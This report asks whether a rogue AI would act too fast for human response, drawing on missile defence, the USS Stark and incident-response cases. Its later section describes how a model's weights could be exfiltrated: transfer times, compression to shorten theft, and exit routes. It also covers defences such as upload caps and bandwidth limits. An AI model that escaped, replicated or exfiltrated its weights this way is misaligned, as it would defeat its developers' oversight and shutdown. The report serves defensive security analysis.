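# Would a rogue AI act too fast for people to respond?

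## Why is close-in missile defence automatic, and why would a rogue AI call for the same?

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues ends its developer and operators have not authorised and that resists or evades correction. Because software runs much faster than human thought, a rogue AI might do its damage before anybody has worked out what is happening. Some people conclude that defenders should prepare automatic responses, which a machine would carry out under rules people had set earlier, without asking for approval each time. The obvious model is the short-range gun on a warship, which fires at an incoming missile by itself because the crew may have only seconds before the missile hits.

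An AI model consists largely of its weights, which are numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The model escapes if a copy of its weights leaves the developer's computers without permission (exfiltration) and runs somewhere the developer cannot switch it off.

A rogue AI's path to disaster roughly divides into five phases, beginning with escape. The system would then need money and computers of its own, which it could use to replicate by setting up more running copies of itself. It could attack other people's computer networks, and finally cause large-scale harm, such as a failed power grid or an epidemic. The phases can overlap or happen in a different order, and a system could do a lot of damage without completing all of them. There is no reason to expect them all to run at the same speed.

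### The last few seconds

Point defence protects one ship, vehicle or site from munitions already on their way to it. At sea, the time it has is mostly a matter of geometry. A missile that skims the waves stays hidden behind the curve of the earth until it is quite close, and the distance at which a ship's radar can first pick it up is, in kilometres,

d ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ is the height of the radar and h₂ the height of the missile, both in metres. The constant is less arbitrary than it looks. From a height h the horizon lies √(2Rh) away, R being the radius of the earth, 6,371 km. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards, and engineers allow for this by pretending that the earth is a third larger than it is. With h in metres, that comes to 4.12√h kilometres. The radar and the missile each have a horizon, and the missile comes into view where the two meet, so the distances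 add.

Put the radar 20 metres above the water and the missile at 5 metres, and the first possible detection comes at about 28 km. What that means in seconds depends on the missile:

| Missile speed | From the horizon (28 km) | Last 2 km | Last mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound | 92 s | 7 s | 5 s |
| 900 m/s, between two and three times the speed of sound | 31 s | 2 s | 2 s |

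The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-controlled Gatling gun, fires 3,000 rounds a minute at missiles that come within about a mile of the ship, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*. At 50 rounds a second, it can fire about 270 shells at the slower missile over that last mile, and about 90 at the faster one.

Ninety-two seconds is enough for a drilled crew to see the track, believe it, tell the officer with authority and get an answer, if nothing else goes wrong. Five seconds is too short, because the gun's chance to stop the missile would be gone before the answer came back. A better radar would not give the gun more time, since that depends only on the gun's reach and the missile's speed. Doubling the height of the mast to 40 metres pushes the first detection out to 35 km, but the 25 seconds this adds against the slower missile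 come at the start of the window. The crew uses that early part for longer-range missiles, decoys and turning the ship, and the gun fires at whatever gets past those defences.

Defenders on land have similarly little time. Without air resistance, a projectile fired at 45 degrees that lands R metres away would fly for √(2R/g) seconds, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. For a target 5 km away that is 32 seconds, and the radar takes some of that time to detect the projectile and work out where it will land. In Sderot, the Israeli town beside the Gaza Strip, the siren gives people about 15 seconds to reach shelter. Iron Dome, the Israeli system of interceptor missiles, works within flight times like these, and its computers predict the point of impact so that the crew can avoid firing interceptors at rockets headed for open ground. The American C-RAM (counter rocket, artillery and mortar)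 system protects bases with a Phalanx mounted on a trailer.

Defences on vehicles have the least time to react. A rocket-propelled grenade that averages 250 metres a second crosses 100 metres in 0.4 seconds, about long enough for a soldier to notice the flash and start to flinch. Protection systems for tanks, such as the Israeli Trophy, have to detect the grenade and shoot at it within that time, which is too short for a person to decide whether to fire.

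### USS Stark

A point-defence gun can also fail by never firing. On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter hit the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf with two Exocet missiles, apparently by mistake, killing 37 of the crew. The Navy finished its investigation that June and later released it, with many passages blacked out, in response to a freedom-of-information request (U.S. Navy, 2018). The missiles take up very little of the investigation's minute-by-minute chronology.

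According to a U.S. Naval Institute commentary, the ship received its first report of the Mirage, relayed from a radar aircraft, at 20:00. The captain knew about it by 20:05, when the fighter was about 200 nautical miles away. At 20:15 he told the officer running the operations room to watch it closely. At 20:50 the sailor who operated the Phalanx went to the toilet, and his post was still vacant when the missiles came. The ship's own radar picked up the aircraft at 20:58. At 21:03, when the Mirage was 43 nautical miles away, a radar operator asked permission to send the standard radio warning, and the officer answered "No, wait". Two minutes later the Mirage turned almost straight towards the ship, and nobody in the operations room noticed.

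The pilot fired his first missile at about 21:07 and his second at about 21:08. A lookout saw a bright light on the horizon, which the crew at first took for another vessel. The officer now noticed the Mirage's change of course and sent for the captain, who was not in his cabin. A sailor ran up to arm the launchers for chaff (metal strips that confuse a missile's radar), which took about 45 seconds. The first missile hit at about 21:09 and the second some 20 to 30 seconds later, and the Stark never fired a weapon.

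The first missile had about 42 km to cover at 300 metres a second, so the crew had about 140 seconds from the launch and 69 minutes from the first report.

The U.S. Navy found that the Phalanx was in "stand-by" throughout. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, Captain Glenn Brindel told reporters that he normally kept it in manual mode, because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that meant no harm. Brindel said manual and the investigators said stand-by, but the gun doesn't open fire on its own in either mode. His reason had been sensible until that evening. Iraqi aircraft flew past American warships daily, and the U.S. Naval Institute counts 330 Iraqi anti-shipping missions in the previous nine months, none of which had hit an American warship.

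Automatic mode might have saved the ship, but this is uncertain. The U.S. Naval Institute thinks the Phalanx might have countered both missiles if the crew had set it to automatic and also turned the ship broadside to the attacker. The missiles came in near the limit of the gun's arc, possibly along the edge of its blind zone. The U.S. Navy adds that the gun had intermittently failed one of its tests because of a badly connected wire, and that the crew had not fired it in practice since 22 March.

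In the last two minutes the Stark's crew were too slow, and the only thing on board that could have made up for it was a gun already in automatic mode. But they had also wasted the hour before that. Three days earlier a Mirage had approached the destroyer Coontz in much the same way. When it came within 39 miles, the Coontz's crew asked it by radio to identify itself, and while they waited for an answer they turned the ship broadside, put a missile on the launcher rail and armed the chaff. The Mirage never turned towards them, and none of these preparations required a machine to make a decision.

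Pre-delegation means authorising a machine or a subordinate in advance to act when an event occurs. People still make the decision, but they make it earlier, at a calmer time, and they can get it wrong then too.

### What people still decide

People therefore still control much of what an "automatic" weapon does. They choose when to switch it on, which sector it covers, what kinds of target it may fire at and when it has to stop. The machine decides only whether a particular track meets those criteria at that moment.

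The US Department of Defense governs autonomous weapons through Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under a definition that Human Rights Watch (2023) traces to the directive's first version, issued in 2012, an autonomous weapon is one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator. A Phalanx in automatic mode fits that definition. American policy does not forbid such weapons or require a person to approve every engagement, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a Washington think tank's analysis written while the 2012 version was still in force. Many people, including some senior officers, believe it does, and the analysis calls an army colonel responsible for requirements at the Pentagon's counter-drone office "simply wrong" for saying so in 2021.

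The directive requires two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to review most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts close-in defence weapons that an operator supervises and that select only materiel (objects, as opposed to people) as targets, if they are used for "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". A time-critical attack leaves too little time for people to respond, and a saturation attack involves more threats at once than people could handle one by one. The weapon must be defending an installation, vehicle, ship or aircraft with people in it.

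This permission is narrow, although it has widened somewhat. The Department of Defense's 2012 text already allowed defence against time-critical or saturation attacks. It explicitly barred selecting humans as targets, where the 2023 text instead uses the word "materiel". The 2012 text covered fixed sites and a ship's or vehicle's own onboard defence. The 2023 text adds networked defence, in which the weapon can be away from the site it protects, and a separate clause for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

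The directive also requires such a weapon to complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Operators need clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The general standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the word "appropriate" allows a Phalanx to fire without a person approving each shot.

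The directive also does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous "cyberspace capabilities", which weakens it as a precedent for automatic counter-measures against an AI on a computer network.

The wording may change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to issue an update and ordered a review every year after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Pentagon's head with concerns about the haste. He asked what would protect service members and allies if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. The 2023 text was still in force in late July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complained that no one could agree on what "autonomous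 weapons" means.

### From missiles to rogue AI

With the military case laid out, the argument by analogy is short:

1. A rogue AI would get from the first visible sign to irreversible harm at machine speed.
2. People need longer than that to notice, decide and act.
3. A response that arrives after the harm is irreversible is worthless.
4. So defenders must authorise automatic responses in advance, as navies do against missiles.

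People are slow, and a response can come too late, but "machine speed" can mean either that a computer performs each step of a task very quickly or that the whole task is finished quickly. Fast steps don't guarantee a fast task, because some steps may involve waiting for something that is not a computer. A missile in the air is fast in both senses because it has only one thing left to do. A rogue AI would have five phases to get through, and the argument holds only if the total time, or at least the last stretch when anyone could still interrupt, is short.

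If an attack is too fast for a human to decide in time, that is a reason to delegate to a machine only when the machine's decision would be better than none. Whether it would be depends on how often the machine fires at the wrong thing and what happens when it does. In a small example from the Stark, the sailor at the ship's electronic-warfare console had turned off the audible alarm for incoming missiles because, he said, it went off too easily.

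In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued that if a machine went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within minutes, hours or days, people would have hardly any opportunity to deliberate, and their fate would depend on preparations they had already made. He was mainly thinking of how people build such a machine and what goals they give it, not of automatic counter-fire, but the case for counter-fire starts from the same premise that people would have too little time to decide. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued against such a sudden jump in ability in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He expected somewhat weaker systems to transform the economy for years before anything so powerful arrived, in which case the first warning would come early and in public. The two disagree about how quickly AI improves, which is a separate question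 from how quickly a given AI could carry out an attack, though people often discuss both together.

Armed forces have recently argued that the speed of war in general may require automation. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets. The new text was reviewed by Bloomberg and quoted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. According to its chapter on the future, the speed of warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". People would then monitor actions that an AI initiates instead of initiating each one themselves. As in the argument about rogue AI, speed is the reason for handing decisions to machines. But here the threat is a human enemy with fast machines, and the decisions are about whom to strike, which is very different from shooting down something that is about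 to hit one's own ship. The same document acknowledges that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas". When Bloomberg asked, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That is hard to reconcile with the doctrine, unless the doctrine is read as a forecast.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on the first version of Directive 3000.09, raised the objection most relevant to automatic responses. In *Army of None* (2018) he compared fast autonomous weapons with the trading programs whose interactions helped to crash American share prices within minutes in May 2010. Stock exchanges can halt trading, but nobody can halt a fight between two hostile militaries, and one side's automatic response may set off the other's. Scharre called this a "flash war". His objection applies little to the Phalanx, because an incoming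 missile has no automatic response to set off. It applies more to automatic responses on networks, where a defender's program may be acting on systems that belong to somebody else and have automatic defences too.

So the analogy is neither silly nor self-evidently sound. It rests on particular features of the missile, and a rogue AI would have to share them, phase by phase, for the conclusion to carry over:

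- The window is short. Inside the gun's reach it lasts two to seven seconds, and no amount of training changes that. For a rogue AI the fair place to start the clock is the earliest sign on which somebody could reasonably have acted. On the Stark that choice made the difference between two minutes and an hour.

- The target is hard to mistake. Very little that is innocent skims the sea towards a warship at nearly the speed of sound. Even so, Captain Brindel worried about harmless aircraft, and in Iraq in 2003 American Patriot batteries, which have a much longer reach than a Phalanx, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 and killed three airmen. An AI agent that copies files, rents computers and opens network connections is doing what legitimate agents also do in the course of ordinary work.

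- The action is local. Phalanx shells fall into the sea within a few kilometres of the ship. Above a town this is already less true, and C-RAM fires shells that destroy themselves in the air so that they do not come down on the neighbours. Disconnecting a network can stop work for people who have never heard of the AI in question.

- A wasted shot costs little. A burst at nothing uses up a few hundred shells. The nearest equivalent against a rogue AI would be a temporary hold, meaning a reversible step such as suspending a process or an account until people have decided. That is cheap if someone looks at it soon. Erasing a company's servers on a false alarm is not.

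## When does a human decision come too late?

Most attacks leave people more time than a missile does in its last mile. Whether that is enough depends on three durations:

- W is the response window. It runs from the first usable warning, which is the earliest signal on which a defender could reasonably act, to the last useful moment, after which no action prevents the harm.
- D is the decision time, from the warning to the order to act, whether a person or a machine gives the order.
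- A is the time the action itself takes after the order.

A response is in time if D + A is shorter than W, so there are three possible outcomes:

1. D + A is shorter than W even when a person decides. People suffice.
2. D + A is shorter than W only when a machine decides. The defender needs an automatic response.
3. A alone is longer than W. Neither helps, because even an instant order comes too late.

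People who guard nuclear material use almost the same test. In *Physical Protection System Design*, Aragon (2013) explains that once a sensor first detects an intruder, someone must check the alarm and guards must arrive before the intruder can cross the remaining ground and barriers to the target. Aragon, who worked at Sandia National Laboratories in the US, calls the last sensor on the intruder's path that still leaves enough time for this the "critical detection point". If the first alarm comes from a sensor further in, the guards arrive after the theft. Weak barriers or slow guards can also make the response too late, and each of these faults needs a different repair.

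*Time-based security explained* (Schwartau, 1998) applied the idea to computers. Its rule is P > D + R, where P is how long the protection holds, D is the time to detect the attack (in this report, D is the time to decide) and R is the time to react. In Schwartau's example, robbers break the unprotected window of a jewellery shop. P is zero, and detection and reaction together take 121 seconds, by which time the robbers are gone.

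Schwartau starts the clock when the attack starts, while W starts only at the warning. If T is the time from the start of the attack to the last useful moment, and S the time from the start to the first usable warning, then

W = T − S

and a response is in time if S + D + A is less than T. An hour saved is worth the same wherever it comes from, but a faster decision can never save more than D. If the warning takes three days and the decision two hours, the fastest machine imaginable gains two hours. When S is longer than T, the window has closed before anyone knows that there was one.

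### A missile, an intrusion and a theft

Suppose a ship has 90 seconds from the moment a missile comes over the horizon, and its crew need 40 seconds to decide, while a machine needs one second. Let A be 45 seconds, which is about how long it took to arm the chaff launchers on the Stark. The table shows what happens if the radar detects the missile late.

| Radar detects the missile | W | D + A, crew | D + A, machine | Outcome |
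|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the horizon | 90 s | 85 s | 46 s | People suffice, just |
| 20 s later | 70 s | 85 s | 46 s | Only a machine is in time |
| 50 s later | 40 s | 85 s | 46 s | Neither is in time |

The crew are equally quick in all three rows, and only the warning time differs. The result in the last row also depends on choosing chaff as the defence. A Phalanx gun that is already switched on needs only a few seconds, so a machine could still respond with it. Whether a decision comes too late always depends on the action being considered.

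Suppose defenders notice a network intrusion one hour after it begins, and the harm is complete at hour six, so W is five hours. If an analyst takes an hour to decide and half an hour to cut off the affected machines, the response is finished with three and a half hours to spare. If the alert arrives at midnight and nobody reads it until eight, the response comes too late, but an automatic response or a night shift would have worked.

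This assumes that all the harm happens at the end, but stolen data usually leave gradually. If they leave at a steady rate over the six hours, the analyst stops the flow after two and a half hours and saves 58 per cent of them. A machine that decides instantly would save 75 per cent, as would the analyst if the warning came at the start instead of an hour in.

Finally, suppose the defenders notice an intrusion three days after the data was stolen. W for preventing the theft is minus 72 hours, so no decision is fast enough. They may still have time to prevent some of the later harms, which have their own windows, for example by changing stolen passwords before anyone uses them.

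An earlier warning would have helped. Suppose the copying took ten hours and a monitoring program flagged it after ten minutes. W would then be 9 hours 50 minutes, easily enough for the analyst's hour and a half. Automation would have saved the data by speeding up detection, with a person still making the decision. Automatic detection and automatic decision are separate improvements, and a defender can adopt either one alone.

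More sensitive detectors also raise more false alarms, which someone has to check. Sandia National Laboratories (2024) counts an alarm as a detection only after an operator has assessed it ("no assessment = no detection"). Under the definitions here, the clock starts instead at the alarm, if a reasonable defender could have acted on it, and the wait for an operator is part of D. If that wait counted as detection time, a company with excellent sensors and nobody watching them would seem to have a detection problem, and might buy more sensors rather than assign someone to watch the ones it has.

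### How long people take

At 07:52 on 22 March 2023, an employee's computer at Capita, a British outsourcing company whose services include administering pensions, downloaded a malicious file. Security software raised a high-priority alert at 08:00. At 12:21 the intruder logged in with an administrator's account that gave access to much of the network. Capita's security team, whose target was one hour, quarantined the computer at 18:07 on 24 March, 58 hours and 7 minutes after the alert.

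These times come from the *Capita plc and CPSL monetary penalty notice*, in which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, explained its fine. Capita detected the intruder quickly but was extremely slow to decide on a response. If the administrator login was the last useful moment to quarantine that one computer, W was 4 hours and 21 minutes. The ICO found that responding within an hour, or at the very least within four, would probably have contained the intruder, who instead took the data of more than six million people out of the network.

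Capita objected that its software had automatically stopped the suspect process at once. The ICO replied that the process had already downloaded two more malicious programs, and that cutting the computer off from the network still needed a person. An automatic quarantine would have isolated the computer in time, but so would a second analyst, since Capita often had only one per shift. The ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025) also criticises the understaffing. From November 2022 until the attack, the team met its one-hour target for fewer than 30 per cent of such alerts.

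The ICO found that 16 other security services had target times for similar alerts of between 15 minutes and four hours, with an average of just over one hour. Those are suppliers' promises, and Capita's record shows that practice can fall far short of them. The ICO also cites an average breakout time (the time an intruder takes to get from the first machine to a second) of 1 hour 58 minutes from CrowdStrike, which sells security software. If that vendor's figure is about right, a one-hour target leaves enough time, but four hours is too long.

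An engineer who is on call at home is slower still, even when awake and competent. On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, the system that processes flight plans for NATS, the UK's air traffic control company, received a plan it could not handle. The main system and its backup both shut themselves down within about 20 seconds. NATS had four hours of flight data in store. The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), an inquiry for the British aviation regulator, gives the sequence:

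| Time after the failure | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0:27 | The engineer on site tries a restart |
| 0:34 | First contact with the on-call specialist, at home |
| 1:40 | They agree that the specialist should come in |
| 3:15 | The specialist arrives |
| 3:21 | Someone contacts the design expert |
| 4:00 | The stored flight data run out |
| 4:07 | The design expert and the software's manufacturer join a call |
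| 5:55 | Automatic processing resumes |

The manufacturer estimates that it had the solution within 30 minutes. The system was restarted 1 hour and 48 minutes after the first call to the manufacturer. If that is the time needed to act (A), NATS had 2 hours and 12 minutes to decide to call, but it took 4 hours and 7 minutes. The manufacturer might have needed longer if NATS had called earlier, because by the time of the actual call the engineers had ruled out several causes. NATS also told the CAA's panel that it would have had to restrict flights after about two hours anyway, because its staff could not keep the data up to date by hand. Meeting that deadline would have left only 12 minutes to decide, which is too short to escalate the problem through each level of engineers in turn.

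Much of this delay comes from staffing. NATS calculated that keeping specialists on site around the clock would take 102 more people and cost between £11.5 million and £16.9 million a year. The panel estimated that the one-day failure cost about £75 million to £100 million in total. A less costly example came in February 2014, when the co-pilot of an Ethiopian airliner hijacked it to Geneva. It landed at 6:02 a.m. without a Swiss fighter escort because the Swiss air force did not fly before 8 a.m.

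NATS reached its chief executive between 63 and 78 minutes after the failure. Reaching several organisations at once took longer, and the first conference call with airlines came after 3 hours and 15 minutes. One group of regional airports learned of the problem from BBC news. The Transport Secretary's briefing came 7 hours and 28 minutes after the failure, an hour and a half after the system was working again. The delay did no harm because nobody needed a decision from the government.

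On 11 September 2001, the order to launch fighters came too late to stop the first hijacked aircraft. Under the procedures of the time, civilian air traffic control could get military help with a hijacking only after several levels of notification and approval at the top of government, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 17*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sept. 11, Minute by Minute* quotes the commission's finding that the military had nine minutes' notice of the first crash. The general in charge of air defence over the continental US told his subordinate to launch fighters and "get authorities later", but the pilots didn't get the order to take off until 8:46, seconds before the aircraft hit the North Tower. Even an instant order would hardly have helped, because the fighters were on Cape Cod, roughly 250 km from Manhattan. Flying that distance at the speed of sound takes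 about 12 minutes, which is longer than the notice the military had.

With United 93, by contrast, the aviation authority's headquarters knew of the hijacking 29 minutes before the crash. Two minutes later, the control centre in Cleveland asked whether anyone had called for fighters and offered to ring a nearby base itself. It was told that people higher up had to make that decision, and no request reached the military before the aircraft came down. Perhaps fighters could not have reached this plane either, but waiting for a decision took up all the time available.

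These cases make people look slower than they usually are, because an alert that an analyst handles in ten minutes doesn't lead to an inquiry. But they do show that people can take hours over things that need minutes. Most of that time goes on noticing the alert, finding the right person and getting permission, and very little goes on thinking.

### Fast in which phase?

The attack on Capita was both fast and slow, depending on which part one times:

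| Phase | When | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 22 March, 07:52 | Minutes |
| Gaining an administrator's account | 22 March, by 12:21 | About 4½ hours |
| Exploring and spreading | 24 to 28 March | Several days |
| Copying data out | From 29 March, 17:26 | More than a day |
| Locking files and resetting passwords | 31 March, 00:22 to 06:07 | Under 6 hours |

Capita's defenders had more than one window to respond, and each allowed a different action. The last phase of the attack gave them less than six hours, in the middle of the night, but the first alert had come more than eight days earlier. After missing that alert, Capita still declared a major incident at 09:22 on 29 March, eight hours before the first data left. By then, quarantining a single laptop was no longer enough.

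The same holds more strongly for a plan with months of preparation and seconds of execution. An intruder might spend three months working through a power company's network and then send one command that switches off a region. The command takes a second or two, so no person, and possibly no machine, could intercept it. People had weeks to respond if the preparation left a usable warning, but otherwise it adds nothing to W, however long it lasted.

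It therefore makes more sense to assess an attack phase by phase than as a whole, asking how long each phase takes, whether it produces a signal that someone could act on, and which actions are still possible at that point. A slow phase gives people no extra time to respond if nobody can detect it.

### Deciding in advance

If most of D is spent finding people and getting permission, planning can remove much of it and still leave a person to judge the case. During the NATS failure, three duty managers met after 1 hour and 28 minutes and agreed which flight restrictions they would need if the repair failed. They then waited while the engineers kept trying. NATS later told Eurocontrol, which manages air traffic flow across Europe, that it needed restrictions. Eurocontrol issued the notice two minutes later, and the restrictions took effect 15 minutes after that. Two organisations can evidently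 act together within minutes when both know the procedure and little is left to discuss.

Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the American East Coast, gave everyone who worked there the authority to stop operations. Just before 5:00 in the morning on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on a company computer and told the control-room supervisor, who ordered a shutdown. In *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021), the company's chief executive told Congress that staff began the shutdown at about 5:55 and had confirmed it along all 5,500 miles of pipeline by 6:10. The "fifteen minutes" in his testimony therefore covers only the shutdown itself, which began about 55 minutes after the employee found the note. This is the company's own account, but even the full 70 minutes is quick for a decision of that size, and nobody needed the chief executive's permission.

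The company did this without a dedicated ransomware plan, Blount acknowledged, according to KTVZ's *Colonial Pipeline CEO defends his handling of ransomware attack*. A general rule about who may stop the pipeline was enough. Capita did have written instructions for the kind of alert it received, but they were of little use during the two days when nobody read the alert.

Planning cannot shorten the time a person needs to look at the evidence and judge it. That may be a few minutes for someone awake and at a screen, and if W is shorter than that, only a machine can respond in time. A quick decision can also be very disruptive. Colonial stopped the pipeline because it did not know whether the malicious software could spread to the computers that control the flow of fuel. It began returning all its lines to service only on the evening of 12 May, five days later, after panic-buying and shortages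 along the East Coast. Letting anybody stop the pipeline speeds up mistaken stops as well as justified ones.

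## How long does it take a model to escape its developer's computers?

"Escape" can mean two things. An AI agent, which is a model that uses tools such as a command line or a web browser, may get into other people's systems while the model still runs on its developer's hardware. Agents have already done this in real incidents. Alternatively, the model's weights may be copied to hardware that the developer does not control, and the model may run there. Anthropic's early Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for training and releasing more dangerous models, gave a model that "autonomously escapes during internal use" as an example of the catastrophic risks the company had to contain. That phrase covers both kinds of escape.

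The developer can switch the model off only while it runs on the developer's own machines. The chance to stop a theft of the model's weights also ends more abruptly than the chance to stop an agent at large. Such an agent does its damage gradually, so stopping it sooner is better, but stopping it late still helps. With weights, nearly everything depends on whether the thief finishes copying them. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that part of a model is worth far less to a thief than all of it. On that assumption, cutting the connection at 95 per cent is almost as good as cutting it at 5 per cent, and cutting it a second after the end achieves nothing. In practice the cutoff may be a little less sharp. A thief with most of the weights could perhaps retrain the rest, and a quick call to the company that hosts the receiving machine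 might catch a lone copy before it is duplicated.

In an intermediate case, an intruder takes over part of the data centre and runs the model there unobserved. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), thought that hackers who did this could cause huge problems, though probably considerably smaller ones than if they stole the weights. The developer can still turn the machines off, but it has to discover the intrusion first.

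### From terabytes to minutes

Copying a file over a network takes as long as its size divided by the speed of the link. File sizes come in bytes and link speeds in bits, and a byte is eight bits, so

t = 8 × size in bytes ÷ speed in bits per second

One terabyte (10¹² bytes) at 10 gigabits a second takes 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

It is hard to check whether a terabyte is realistic, because companies that keep their weights secret mostly keep the size secret too. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at about a trillion parameters, which are the individual numbers that make up the weights. A trillion parameters take up one terabyte at one byte each, or two terabytes at two bytes each. Brown and colleagues assume a model similar to OpenAI's GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters at two bytes each, which comes to 3.6 terabytes.

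| Speed of the link | 1 TB | 3.6 TB | 3.6 TB compressed 16 times (225 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 80 s | 5 min | 18 s |
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 min | 48 min | 3 min |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 h | 8 h | 30 min |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9 days | 33 days | 50 h |

These are the shortest possible times. They assume that the thief can use the whole link and that the storage at both ends keeps up, which at 100 gigabits a second means handling 12.5 gigabytes every second.

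The last column depends on how far a model can be compressed without ruining it. Companies commonly run their models at two to four times compression. A thief can compress a model further, because it doesn't have to serve users while compressed and extra training can repair some damage later. Brown and colleagues report compression of 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs", which in their calculations shortens a theft from months to days.

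Their measurements support the lower figure much better than the higher one. They compressed a model of 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, a reduction of about 14 times rather than 16, then trained it on a billion tokens (word fragments) to recover lost performance. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25 per cent, fell from 56.5 to 54.9. A model of 7 billion parameters did worse, falling from 70.5 to 48.5 at about 1.5 bits, although it got only a twentieth as much repair training. The highest figures come from a 70-billion-parameter model whose compressed weights stayed close to the originals, but the researchers did not run full evaluations on it. Larger models seemed easier to compress, so a model with a trillion parameters might shrink further, but nobody has shown this.

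The repair is also an obstacle for a rogue AI, because the AI needs computers to do the extra training before the copy is very useful.

### Before the first byte leaves

An agent's commands usually run on a different machine from the ones that hold the model's weights and compute its output. Developers often deliberately cut that machine off from the others. To copy itself out, a rogue model would have to get into the machines that hold the weights, find the files, and have somewhere to send about a terabyte of data.

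Anthropic says the "ASL-3" protections it switched on in May 2025 include controls that cover a theft "from initial entry points through lateral movement to final extraction". Lateral movement means spreading from machine to machine inside a network. Each stage takes time and may set off an alarm, so the first usable warning can come well before extraction starts.

Human thieves can spend much longer preparing than copying, as they did at Capita, where a week passed before any data left. The intruders there wanted many people's records, which were scattered over a large network, whereas a model's weights are a few big files in a few places. We can't tell from one ransomware case whether a model would be quicker or slower than human thieves. It might be quicker because it works around the clock, or slower because an AI company guards its weights better than Capita guarded its pension records.

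There are also quicker ways out. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected companies to scale this back. Controls at the data centre would not protect a copy on a laptop at home. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) points out that weights in a data centre can leave only through its internet connection or physically, for example on a hard drive. A model would need a human accomplice to take the hard drive out.

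### Making the exit narrow

Much of the later work on protecting weights builds on a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. They identified 38 distinct attack methods and defined five security levels, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. A developer at level 1 can probably stop amateurs, one at level 3 can probably stop criminal syndicates or insiders, and one at level 5 can plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

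One defence specific to AI is to cap the total amount of data a developer ever sends out. Weights are so much larger than the text a model writes that a cap can let the text out but not the weights. Greenblatt calculated the sizes for an imagined GPT-6 with weights of 100 terabytes. If it wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of the 8 billion people on earth, that would be 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens. Compressed to 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights. With such a cap, even an intruder who controlled every server inside could not get the model out over the network.

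The figure of 0.1 bits per token was optimistic. A small experiment that Redwood Research published with the proposal got below one bit per token, but reaching 0.1 looked unlikely without further measures. At one bit per token, the books are as large as the weights. Greenblatt, who said he was no security expert, thought the idea had about a 25 per cent chance of cheaply ruling out theft over the network, and about a 60 per cent chance of being at least a useful defence.

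A cap on speed is less ambitious. To make the theft of one terabyte last 30 days, the developer would have to hold outgoing traffic to about 3 megabits a second. Whether it can do so depends on what it sells. Brown and colleagues estimate how much data users receive each day and how much of that traffic a thief could misuse. At the upper end of their assumptions, their formula gives these times for the 3.6-terabyte model:

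| What an average user receives in a day | Uncompressed | Compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| The text and one image | 4 months | 4 days |
| The text, the image and 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4½ hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

A company that sells text can strictly limit how fast data leaves its computers, but one that streams video would have to keep the weights on separate machines with their own slower connection.

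A slower theft gives defenders more time to respond only if they are looking for it. If the chance of detection on any one day is p, a theft that lasts T days goes unnoticed with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. Brown and colleagues set p at 0.1 per cent, a value they call "highly situational". At that rate, a four-month theft goes unnoticed 89 per cent of the time. If p were 5 per cent, it would go unnoticed about once in 400 attempts, but a four-day theft would still go unnoticed four times out of five.

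Anthropic's 2025 protections included "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Its security systems can also block unusual traffic that suggests a theft. The company expected to eventually set the limits so low that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for someone who had already "significantly compromised" its systems. It did not publish the limits. The protections were mainly meant to stop sophisticated attackers other than states.

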